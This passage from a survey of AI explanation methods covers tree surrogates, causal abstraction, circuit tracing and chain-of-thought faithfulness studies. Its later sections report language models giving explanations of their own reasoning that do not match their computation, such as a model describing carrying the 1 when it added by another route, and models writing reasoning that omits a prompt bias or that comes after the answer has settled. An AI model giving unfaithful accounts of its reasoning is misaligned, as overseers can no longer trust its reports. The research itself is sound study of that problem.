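Rudin would call surrogates like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. The name is sensible because the regression describes who tends to get high scores.

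In the power grid study, Dmitruka and Freivalds had access to both models, so they shuffled each feature's values among the cases and measured how much each model's performance dropped. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree on how the equipment was connected. This test can mislead when features are correlated, as these probably are. But if the result is roughly right, an engineer reading the tree's path would get the wrong reasons for many of the network's actions, even when both models chose the same action.

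### Explaining a network or replacing it

People use distilled trees either to explain the decisions of a network that stays in use or to make decisions in the network's place, and the two uses are easy to confuse. When the tree makes the decisions, its path records the actual computation, however poorly the tree copies the network.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, explain a software agent's behaviour by fitting a decision tree to it. They extract the tree's path for the agent's current state and have a language model put that path into words. They acknowledge that the tree doesn't explicitly model causes. In their tests, the agents followed hand-written programs, so they knew the agents' real goals.

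One agent was exploring a building to find victims. In 20 cases where the agent was pursuing a long-term goal, the method predicted its next action correctly 95% of the time. The explanations identified the agent's general strategy 90% of the time, but its specific goal only 25% of the time. Some of these errors may come from the language model rather than the tree. Even so, accurate predictions of the agent's actions were poor evidence that the stated goal was right.

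When the tree replaces the network, its performance matters more than how closely it matches the network. The power-grid tree did better than the network it was fitted to copy, although it often chose a different action. In 100 simulated episodes of up to three weeks, the network kept the grid running to the end in 37 and the tree in 59. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and sometimes picked a poor action at random, whereas the tree always picks the same action in the same state. They don't consider the tree safe enough to use without safeguards, and in one episode it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

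This success won't carry over to every network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER's trees perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the teacher network well.

Replacing the network with the tree also makes formal proofs about the tree more useful, because the tree is then the model that acts. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a tree would never lose a simplified game of Pong. The tree had a perfect score in play, but the proof program found a starting position from which the tree would miss the ball. After the researchers made the paddle slightly longer, the proof succeeded.

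A tree can also take over from a neural network gradually. Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, tested this on a simulated warehouse robot that sometimes gets stuck. Every two seconds, a supervisor reads a status report and decides whether the robot should carry on, wait, plan a new route or call a human. At first the supervisor is a language model, GPT-6 Luna, and the program stores its answers as rules in a tree. Once the language model has given a rule's answer in two separate episodes, the tree handles the reports that match that rule, and the language model handles only the rest.

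Across 200 warehouse layouts, calls to the language model fell from 1.8 per episode to 0.1. The researchers tested the finished trees without the language model on 20 new layouts. The trees handled an average of 18.3 correctly, compared with 16.3 for the language model alone and 18 for rules written by hand. With only 20 layouts and three runs, the trees' lead over the hand-written rules means little, but they clearly did at least as well as the language model they learned from.

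During the changeover, the robot's records have to show whether the tree or the language model produced each order. If a rule in the tree produced the order to wait, the tree's path shows what triggered it. If the language model produced the order, a matching rule that the program added afterwards only copies the model's answer. In both cases, the rule doesn't record why the language model chose that order.

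The path also can't show whether waiting helped. To find out, Ceder and colleagues reran episodes in the simulator with one order replaced by "carry on". Under one early rule, the robot waited whenever a pedestrian was in the way. The rule had looked successful because the pedestrian usually walked on and the robot then moved again. In the reruns, the robot usually arrived just as soon or sooner without waiting, so the program retired the rule. But when the robot practised repeatedly on the same layout, the language model tended to repeat its earlier answer, and in two runs the program relearned the retired rule.

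## Explanations tested by changing a network's internal activity

A tree fitted to copy a network can match its outputs without computing them the same way, so we have to look at what happens inside the network to find out how it produces them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that in one sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but a list of billions of multiplications doesn't help anyone understand it.

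People want a short account of the main steps and a way to check that the network goes through them. Causal abstraction is a theory of how to check. It requires a simple model of the steps, a mapping from that model's variables to parts of the network, and experiments that change those parts.

### Copying activity from one run into another

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method using a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two and then adds the third:

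- *s* = *x* + *y*
- *output* = *s* + *z*

No part of the network is labeled *s*, so the researcher has to propose a part that corresponds to it, such as a group of neurons in a middle layer.

To test the proposal, we run the network on 1, 2 and 3, and it outputs 6. We then run it on 4, 6 and 9 and record the activity of the chosen neurons. Finally, we run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace those neurons' activity with the recorded activity and let the rest of the network finish. This is an interchange intervention. If the neurons hold *x* + *y*, the copied value is 10, and the network should now output 10 + 3 = 13. Other hypotheses predict other outputs:

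| What the neurons hold | Output after copying |
|---|---|
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| *x* | 9 |
| *x* + *y* | 13 |
| *y* + *z* | 16 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 19 |

One match could be luck, so researchers repeat the experiment with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of experiments in which the network's output matches the simple model's. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a network with two true-or-false inputs. The four possible combinations of inputs form 16 ordered pairs, and copying each of the simple model's two internal variables between the members of every pair makes 32 experiments. The network fails six, so it scores 81.25% even though it normally gives the right answer for all four combinations.

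The same kind of experiment can distinguish the lender's two trees, which SHAP and fidelity could not. Suppose we run applicant 3, who has neither problem, through each tree, but replace the debt question's result with its result from applicant 1's run. The original tree declined applicant 1 at the payment question, so the debt question's recorded result is "not declined here", and applicant 3 still gets the loan. In the tree that asks the debt question first, the recorded result is "declined", so the tree declines applicant 3.

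In a larger network, a variable may be spread over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore maps variables to directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this method to GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, it tests whether the network has added nothing yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers. A hypothesis may hold for only some inputs, so the paper combines several simple models for a more accurate account.

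### Circuit tracing

It is easy to guess how a network might add three numbers, but much harder with how a language model answers a question. Researchers therefore look for circuits, sets of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues also mention a different approach from the 1990s, which sorted the internal activity of small networks into a few states and described each network as a machine that moves between those states as it processes its input.

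Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's layers of neurons. It has 30 million features, units that are inactive most of the time and often respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas.
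2. For a given prompt, add correction terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong. Keep the original model's attention, which moves information between words, exactly as it was.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and drop the small contributions. The result is called an attribution graph.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Change those features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

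When the prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also included a shortcut that skipped the Texas step. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This test is close to an interchange intervention and is strong evidence that the answer depended on a step representing the state.

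Another prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder problems, for which features had also been active.

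### How the model adds 36 and 59

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer: features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" led to "near 92". The other worked out the last digit: features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 led to "ends in 5". Together, the paths gave 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. The reply describes a correct way to add, and most readers would believe it, but it doesn't match the method the researchers found.

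Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights improved its predictions, and it learned to explain addition from examples of explanations in its training data, so nothing in training required its explanations to match the method it uses.

The last-digit features also became active in text that didn't mention addition. One example was a citation to volume 36 of a journal for which adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year, so the year had to be 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that these features affect the last digit, but weaker evidence that the two paths are the whole method.

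### How much of the computation the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among those successes. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The explanation is incomplete partly because the replacement model doesn't fully match the original. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, reports that replacing the model's neurons with the features produces the same output in about 50% of cases. The correction terms remove the mismatch for any one prompt, but nobody can interpret them.

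The graphs also treat the model's attention as fixed, so they can't explain why it attended to one word and not another. In a prompt about the opposite of "small", one crucial interaction seemed to work by changing where the model attended, an effect the method could not detect. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread extends the graphs to cover attention.

The experiments in step 5 are not fully independent of the graph. When the researchers change a feature, they hold activity fixed in the layers up to a chosen point, which guarantees that the effects before that point match the direct effects in the graph. After that point, the graph may show chains of influence that don't exist in the original model, which Lindsey and colleagues call "mechanistic unfaithfulness". They rely most on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento", because this problem doesn't affect those changes.

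Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to describe models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) lists more immediate aims, including finding the causes of particular incidents of misbehaviour. Finding the cause of one action is a smaller task than describing the whole model.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these single out one explanation. They trained small networks on simple true-or-false functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. Many candidates passed, as different circuits reproduced the same behaviour and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the interchange tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network. The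 researchers can't tell which of these accounts of a single model is right, whereas the Rashomon set involves many models that fit the same data.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier findings that, in large networks, paraphrasing the prompts can produce a substantially different circuit for the same behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, were consistent across examples of a task. But different tasks used largely the same blocks, so the circuits revealed little about any one task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their tasks but varied from one example to the next.

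*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that discovery programs often find circuits with different structures that carry out the same computation. This could explain much of the variation between paraphrases. It doesn't explain Méloux and colleagues' finding about algorithms, because those accounts described different steps.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by some of the same researchers, is about false positives. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as some heat maps can. The paper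 recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, as the table for the three-number sum does on a small scale.

### When the mapping does the work

The mapping can also be so flexible that it does the calculation itself. Suppose that an early layer only passes on *x*, *y* and *z*. We can rewrite its contents as (*x* + *y*, *x*, *z*), which loses no information. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3 this gives (3, 1, 3), and for 4, 6 and 9 it gives (10, 4, 9). If we copy only the first entry of the second run into the first run, we get (10, 1, 3), which translates back to *x* = 1, *y* = 9 and *z* = 3. The later layers add these up and output 13. The layer therefore passes the test for holding *x* + *y*, although our mapping computed that sum and the layer did not.

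Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they call reasonable, sufficiently flexible mappings can match any network to any algorithm. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that a network uses a given algorithm unless we limit the mapping.

Most researchers allow only linear mappings because they think networks represent concepts as directions. This rules out the most extreme cases but not every false match, since the rewriting above is linear if the layer stores the numbers as plain quantities. Testing rival hypotheses also helps. Copying *x* alone in that layer would give 9, which would show that the network had not yet combined the numbers.

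Whether the limit to linear mappings is justified depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends causal abstraction, notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do.

Evidence from late 2026 casts some doubt on the linear theory. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that made a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the model's activity. Hewitt also found two directions that each produced one behaviour but together produced an unrelated third. Hewitt had searched for directions with such effects, so the model may not use them on its own. Hewitt responds that directions found by other methods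 are no more natural.

### Routes that the network doesn't normally use

Even a linear mapping can produce an effect through a part of the network that is normally idle. For example, a network might have two neurons, *u* and *d*. The activity of *u* varies with the input, but nothing later in the network uses it. The activity of *d* is always 0 in normal use, but changing it would change the output.

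Suppose a researcher treats the total *u* + *d* as one variable. In the first run *u* is 0, in the second it is 2, and *d* is 0 in both. To copy the total of 2 into the first run while keeping the difference *u* − *d* at 0, the program has to set both neurons to 1. This activates *d* and changes the output. The researcher may conclude that the network uses the total, although neither neuron affects the output in normal use. Copying the neurons one at a time would expose the mistake, because neither copy would change the output.

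The strength of an intervention can also limit what it shows. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym instead of an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength. The model then gave a suitable synonym, which shows that the features can have this effect but not how much they contribute at their normal strength.

Halpern dealt with odd verdicts about causes by giving less weight to abnormal situations. The same approach makes sense for interventions on a network, where a result is more convincing if it holds for interventions of ordinary strength and on many different inputs. Abnormal states can't be excluded entirely, because almost any intervention puts the network in a state it wouldn't have reached on its own.

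### Networks trained to have simpler circuits

Developers can train a network so that its circuits are easier to find than those in an ordinary network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each part connects to only a few others. On a set of simple tasks, their circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text about as well. Each circuit could do its task alone, and performance dropped severely when the researchers disabled the circuit and left the rest of the network intact.

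*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights. It succeeds for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not for those in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. However, sparse models are less capable than ordinary ones.

The 2025 paper also trains "bridges" that translate between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one. If the bridges work well, people could use the sparse model to study a model already in use. The sparse model would then be a kind of surrogate, so researchers would need to test its circuits in the original model, as they do with the features in an attribution graph.

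### How readable single neurons are

Circuit tracing uses a replacement model because single neurons long seemed too confusing to study. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

Several 2026 studies suggest that neurons are more readable than this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of learned features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

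In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is a neuron's positive or negative activity, taken separately. Many neurons that look jumbled first detected one idea and then came to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

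Anthropic's researchers got a similar result by looking at what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, though these triggers have little in common. In about 1% or fewer of the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

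Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models pack concepts together in the channel that carries information between layers, rather than in MLP neurons. If so, a model could have both readable neurons and superposition.

Even if each neuron is readable, a decision is hard to follow when too many neurons are involved. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activity in one model's specialised "expert" neurons, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one (21.5% against 37.9%). But for each word or part of a word, it needed far more of them, about 286,000 against 14,000. In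 Lipton's terms, a network like this could be decomposable, with a meaning for every part, but far too large for anyone to simulate.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most single neurons are therefore not but-for causes of the answer, because the remaining neurons can still produce it. For much the same reason, neither of applicant 1's problems was a but-for cause of the rejection.

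### Why "post-hoc" doesn't settle the matter

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 and the model's explanation about carrying the 1 are both post-hoc, since both came after the model was trained and gave its answer. But the graph led to testable predictions about the effects of changing particular features. The model's explanation did not match what the researchers found.

A "post-hoc" account is one produced after the fact, and it may or may not be causal. The Dallas example shows that such an account can identify a real cause, at least for one step of one answer. Even if the designers had labelled that step "state" before training, someone would still have had to change it and see whether "Austin" became "Sacramento" to show that it was a cause.

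## Step-by-step reasoning written by language models

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its answer to 36 + 59 before it explained how it had added the numbers, so the explanation can't have helped cause the answer. Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece can depend on all the text before it, so the written reasoning may help cause the answer.

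Suppose the lender gives a language model the two-question rule and the application from applicant 3, who has neither problem. The model writes: "There is no missed payment. There is no high debt. Approve." This looks just like a path through the lender's tree.

### Two routes to the answer

Let *X* be the application, *S* the written steps and *A* the answer. The arrows show what can affect what:

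- Decision tree: *X* → *S* → *A*
- Language model: *X* → *S* → *A*, and also *X* → *A*

In the tree, the application affects the decision only through the answers to the questions, so the decision can be worked out from those answers alone and *A* = *g*(*S*). When the language model produces the word "approve", its input still includes the application as well as the steps it has written, so *A* = *g*(*X*, *S*). The model could compute the decision directly from the application and write steps that have no effect on the decision.

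Both routes can produce the same text, so we can't tell which one the model used by reading the steps. We can test this by editing a step, leaving the application unchanged and letting the model finish. If we change applicant 3's first step to "There is a missed payment", the rule implies "decline". A model that still approves the loan has used something other than the edited step.

*Listen-to-Reason*, a system that answers questions about sound recordings, is a clear example of the direct route. One part of the system describes a clip in words, and a language model answers from the description. When *Listen-to-Reason* (2026) changed the description so that it was wrong about the fact in question, 78.3% of the model's correct answers became wrong. For questions about which language someone was speaking, only 8.0% did, but the model could also get the language from a transcript in the description.

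An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the original step had no effect, because the application can be a backup, as the debt question was for applicant 1. A model may use its written steps when they agree with the application and rely on the application instead when they don't.

### The first tests, and newer models

Two papers from 2023 established this line of research. Miles Turpin and colleagues added a feature to the prompt that pushed the model towards a particular answer, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the correct option always came first. The models often gave that answer and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the feature. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the model's reasoning short or put mistakes into it, and the answer often stayed the same.

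A 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, cited in *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026), found the same problem in reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how the model receives a cue about the preferred answer, so a single score for a model can be misleading.

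There is less public evidence about the most capable models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but does not report on it systematically. Most of the experiments below use small or medium-sized open models, because researchers need full control of a model's text to edit its steps.

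### Editing checklists, rubrics and queries

It is often unclear what answer should follow from an edited piece of free-form reasoning. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoid this problem by using tasks in which the model first writes a structure that completely determines the answer:

- To grade a chemistry answer, the model marks six to eight rubric items as true or false. Each item has a weight, and the weights of the true items add up to the score.
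- To check a claim, it answers up to seven yes-or-no questions, which determine the verdict.
- To check a statement against a table, it writes a database query whose result settles whether the statement is true.
- To predict the output of a short program, it writes down the values of the variables step by step.

The researchers then edited the structure. If it was correct, they introduced a mistake that implied a different answer, such as a flipped rubric item. If it was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one. They gave the model the original task and the edited structure and asked for the answer again.

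They did this with twelve models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families, which ranged from 1.7 billion to 235 billion weights. These are the averages across the twelve:

| Task | Answer matched the model's own structure | Answer matched the edited structure |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | 63% | 58% |
| Checking a claim | 70% | 55% |
| Checking a table | 29% | 48% |
| Predicting a program's output | 46% | 30% |

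Somov and colleagues' main measure counts a case only if the answer matched the structure both before and after the edit. On average, that happened in 46% of cases for grading and for checking claims, and in 22–23% for the other two tasks.

Larger models were generally better at following edited rubrics, and the three largest did so at least 77% of the time. A score is hard to guess without adding up the items, so using the rubric was probably the easiest way to get the answer. With programs, the largest model's answer matched the values it had written 74% of the time but followed edited values only 17% of the time, probably because it could work out the output from the program itself.

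Ignoring the edit was arguably sensible there, since the edited values were often wrong and the standard instructions included no warning that they might have been changed. But stronger instructions hardly helped. When the researchers told two of the models in one version to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, results improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

The models also followed edits that introduced mistakes more often than edits that corrected them. This is a problem for a teacher or doctor who wants to fix a model's checklist, because most of their edits will be corrections.

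The gap nearly disappeared when the model had to pass its structure to a separate program that calculated the answer. In most of these tests, fewer than 3% of answers matched before the edit but not after it. Somov and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly struggled with the calculation, except on the programming task, where they think the models had been bypassing the structure. But the separate program both does the calculation and prevents the model from bypassing the structure, so this experiment can't show how much each problem contributed.

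### Contradicting the first step

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tested free-form reasoning by an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Khanzadeh replaced the agent's first step with one that contradicted it, then let the agent write the remaining steps and a new answer. A second language model judged how similar the two answers were. The answer was essentially unchanged for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of maths questions. In one case the agent had to start from the premise that humans aren't causing global warming, and it still gave almost the same final answer as before.

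Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "theater", but the experiment does not establish that. The agent wrote its later steps after the edit, and Khanzadeh observes that it often noticed the contradiction and returned to its original view. In those cases the answer may have depended on the corrected steps, so the steps as a whole may have been a but-for cause of the answer even though the first step was not. The percentages are also uncertain, because the paper mentions 500 questions in one place and an audit of 30 traces in another.

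The difference between subjects is more informative. When a step is wrong, the model can still use a fact it has memorised, but it usually has no memorised answer to a new calculation.

### Steps written after the answer has settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied when the answer settles inside the model. They used nine open models and seven sets of problems in maths, logic, planning and science. After each written step, they converted the model's internal activity into probabilities for the next word. They counted the model as committed once the right answer had a probability above 30%, then checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. Internal commitment and the written text matched on 61.9% of steps.

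In 58% of about 168,000 mismatches, the most common type, a step barely changed the internal probability. Usually the model had already settled on an answer and kept writing what looked like reasoning. On one planning problem, a model had settled on its answer by the first step.

Li and colleagues then replaced one of these steps with text from elsewhere, which left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing other steps lowered it more. They also found that cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave 7.8 percentage points higher accuracy than cutting it off at a random step. The second result is partly expected, since a random cut will often come before the model has settled on an answer, but both results suggest that much of the later text wasn't needed.

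Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. The models often moved from changeable guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

In these studies, the early reasoning steps may have helped to settle the answer, although steps written after it had settled can't have. The agreement in Li and colleagues' study ranged from 4% for one model on planning problems to 91% for another on logic problems. It tended to be lowest where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most, although that pattern depended heavily on the planning problems. A trace can therefore contain a part that produced the answer and a part that didn't, with nothing in the wording to mark the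 boundary.

### When the answer needs the written steps

Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing anything down, the model can only solve it by using what it writes. They found that forcing a wrong step into the reasoning on such tasks changed the final answer accordingly.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used invented words so that the model couldn't fall back on memorised answers. It had to look up a chain of two to six facts in its prompt, each leading to the next, and write down every intermediate result. When the researchers changed an intermediate result in the text, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave the answer implied by the change 88.2% of the time.

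Another experiment, an interchange intervention, left the written word alone but replaced the internal activity at that word with activity from a run in which the step had a different result. The answer changed as predicted 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the replacement was at a random position. Doing the same to the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so the written steps carried almost as much of the effect as the facts. For a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the replacement worked 54.8% of the time overall, falling from 68% for chains of two facts to 30% for chains of six.

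Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates faithfulness, because a model may simply reread the altered text. The lower figure could be an underestimate, because they replaced the activity at only one layer at a time and left the original word in the text, where earlier layers could read it.

Training can make a model's answer depend more on its written steps, but not reliably. Somov and colleagues trained two models on pairs of responses, one that followed an edited structure and one that ignored it, to make the first kind more likely. For one model with 8 billion weights, the share of grading cases in which the answer matched the structure both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 73%. When the same model checked claims, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but its answers did not depend more on the checklist, as the share that matched both times went from 31%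 to 29%.

### Robots and cars that write before they act

Some models for robots and self-driving cars take in camera images and an instruction, write a few sentences of reasoning, and then choose an action. Researchers can edit these sentences and watch what the robot does.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured both routes in a simulated robot arm. They picked ten tasks set in the same scene, so the camera image alone doesn't show which task the arm should do. One instruction was "turn on the stove", and they could replace "stove" with another object, such as "cream cheese box", in the instruction, the reasoning or both.

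When the researchers gave the robot the wrong instruction, it also wrote the wrong reasoning, and its success rate fell by 85.8 percentage points. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning the robot would have written for the right one, the success rate rose by 47.8 points, still 38 points below its original level. With the right instruction and the wrong reasoning, the success rate fell by 20.8 points. So the reasoning had a large effect on the robot's actions, but the instruction also affected them directly.

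Trinh and colleagues describe earlier work by Michał Zawalski and colleagues in which human corrections to a robot's reasoning raised its success rate on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found an even stronger effect in a driving model that chooses a direction. The model normally scored 72.1% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong choices and missed ones. Its score fell to 11.8% when they replaced its reasoning with unrelated reasoning, and to 16.8% when they kept its description of the scene and changed only the directions it mentioned. The effect was much smaller on a second task, planning a path to a target, where the average error rose from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

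But the reasoning didn't improve the model's choices. The same model scored 73.5% with no reasoning, and 74.5% after the researchers trained it to choose a direction first and explain the choice afterwards. A weaker version did benefit from writing its reasoning first (68.9% against 63.7%). The stronger version was more accurate when the explanation came too late to affect the decision, so developers may have to choose between the best driving and a trace that caused it.

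In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a driving model's reasoning without giving up much accuracy. They rewarded the model when its reasoning fitted the scene, was coherent from step to step and matched the path it planned. Its reasoning passed all these checks in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded mainly for accurate paths, but its path errors were about 4% larger than the other model's.

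Foutter and colleagues call this kind of consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model could plan its path in some other way and then write reasoning to match. They therefore added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 pictures of roads. The reasoning and the path both responded properly in 7.6% of cases, against 4.5% for the model trained for accurate paths. The difference is only two pictures, which is weak evidence of an improvement, and both models failed nearly every time.

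### Whether language models can explain decisions

People also use language models to explain other people's decisions. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that the usual evidence doesn't support this use. Wang distinguishes between predicting what someone will choose, writing a plausible reason for the choice, and explaining the choice, which requires an account that reflects what actually produced or shaped it.

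A model might predict that a person will refuse a bet and add that people dislike losing money. A system that predicts the choice some other way and then adds a familiar psychological explanation could produce the same output. Accurate predictions and convincing reasons therefore can't show that the model has identified why the person refused. Even reasoning that improves the model's predictions isn't enough, because it may accurately describe how the model reached its prediction without describing how the person decided.

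Wang proposes four conditions for anyone who claims more. They should say exactly what the explanation is about, such as a dislike of losses or a failure to notice part of the offer. They should rule out a system that only predicts and narrates. They should test the claim in a way that suits it, for example by describing the same bet in terms of gains and seeing whether people's choices change as the explanation implies. And they should limit the claim to the tasks and people they studied.

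Under this standard, language models can still be used as predictors and as a source of hypotheses, and Wang doesn't say that they can never explain decisions. The standard also seems reasonable for a model's account of its own decisions, and it is easier to meet there because we can rerun the model with one step changed. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's result supports a limited claim of this kind, about one small model and one type of problem. The standard would be harder to meet if the lender asked a language model why a loan officer had rejected someone last year, because nobody could rerun the officer's decision with one step changed.

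### Three ways to use a language model with the lender's tree

The lender might want a language model because its applications arrive as letters and bank statements rather than as a table with a column for debt. There are at least three ways to combine the model with the tree, and they guarantee different things:

| Arrangement | Do the written answers match the application? | Does the decision follow from the written answers? |
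|---|---|---|
| The model decides, then writes a path | not guaranteed | not guaranteed; the path comes too late to affect the decision |
| The model has the tree in its instructions and follows it | not guaranteed | not guaranteed, but testable by editing |
| Code runs the tree and the model answers each question | not guaranteed | guaranteed |

If the model decides before it writes the path, the path may still be accurate, since the same internal computation could have produced both. Editing the path can't test this, because the decision has already been made. Someone would have to change the application or the model's internal activity instead.

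If the model follows the tree in its instructions, the written steps can affect the decision, but so can anything else in the application, such as the applicant's address. The model may also get a value wrong even when it is already in the text. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) asked small models to repeat a value from earlier in their prompt. With about a thousand words or parts of words in between, one model got none of 400 cases right, but it got 399 right when they restated the value closer to the question. In a similar test over a shorter distance, a simple program could recover the right value from the model's internal activity in 74% of the cases that the model got wrong.

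In the last arrangement, code sends the model a question such as "Has this applicant missed a payment?", reads the answer and chooses the branch. The code never passes the application to the final step, so the application can affect that step only through the model's answers, and the record of questions and answers is the actual path through the tree. *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design to score recordings of children. A language model answers each question in a clinical decision tree without seeing its earlier answers. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for travel prices. A language model extracts information and chooses between options, and ordinary code does all the arithmetic.

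This design doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. Gao and colleagues tested it on 8,276 questions about whether a written rule applies to someone's situation. A model answered about three of the tree's questions per case with yes, no or unknown, and the resulting decisions were right 67.7% of the time. The same model was right 68.2% of the time when they asked it for the final decision directly.

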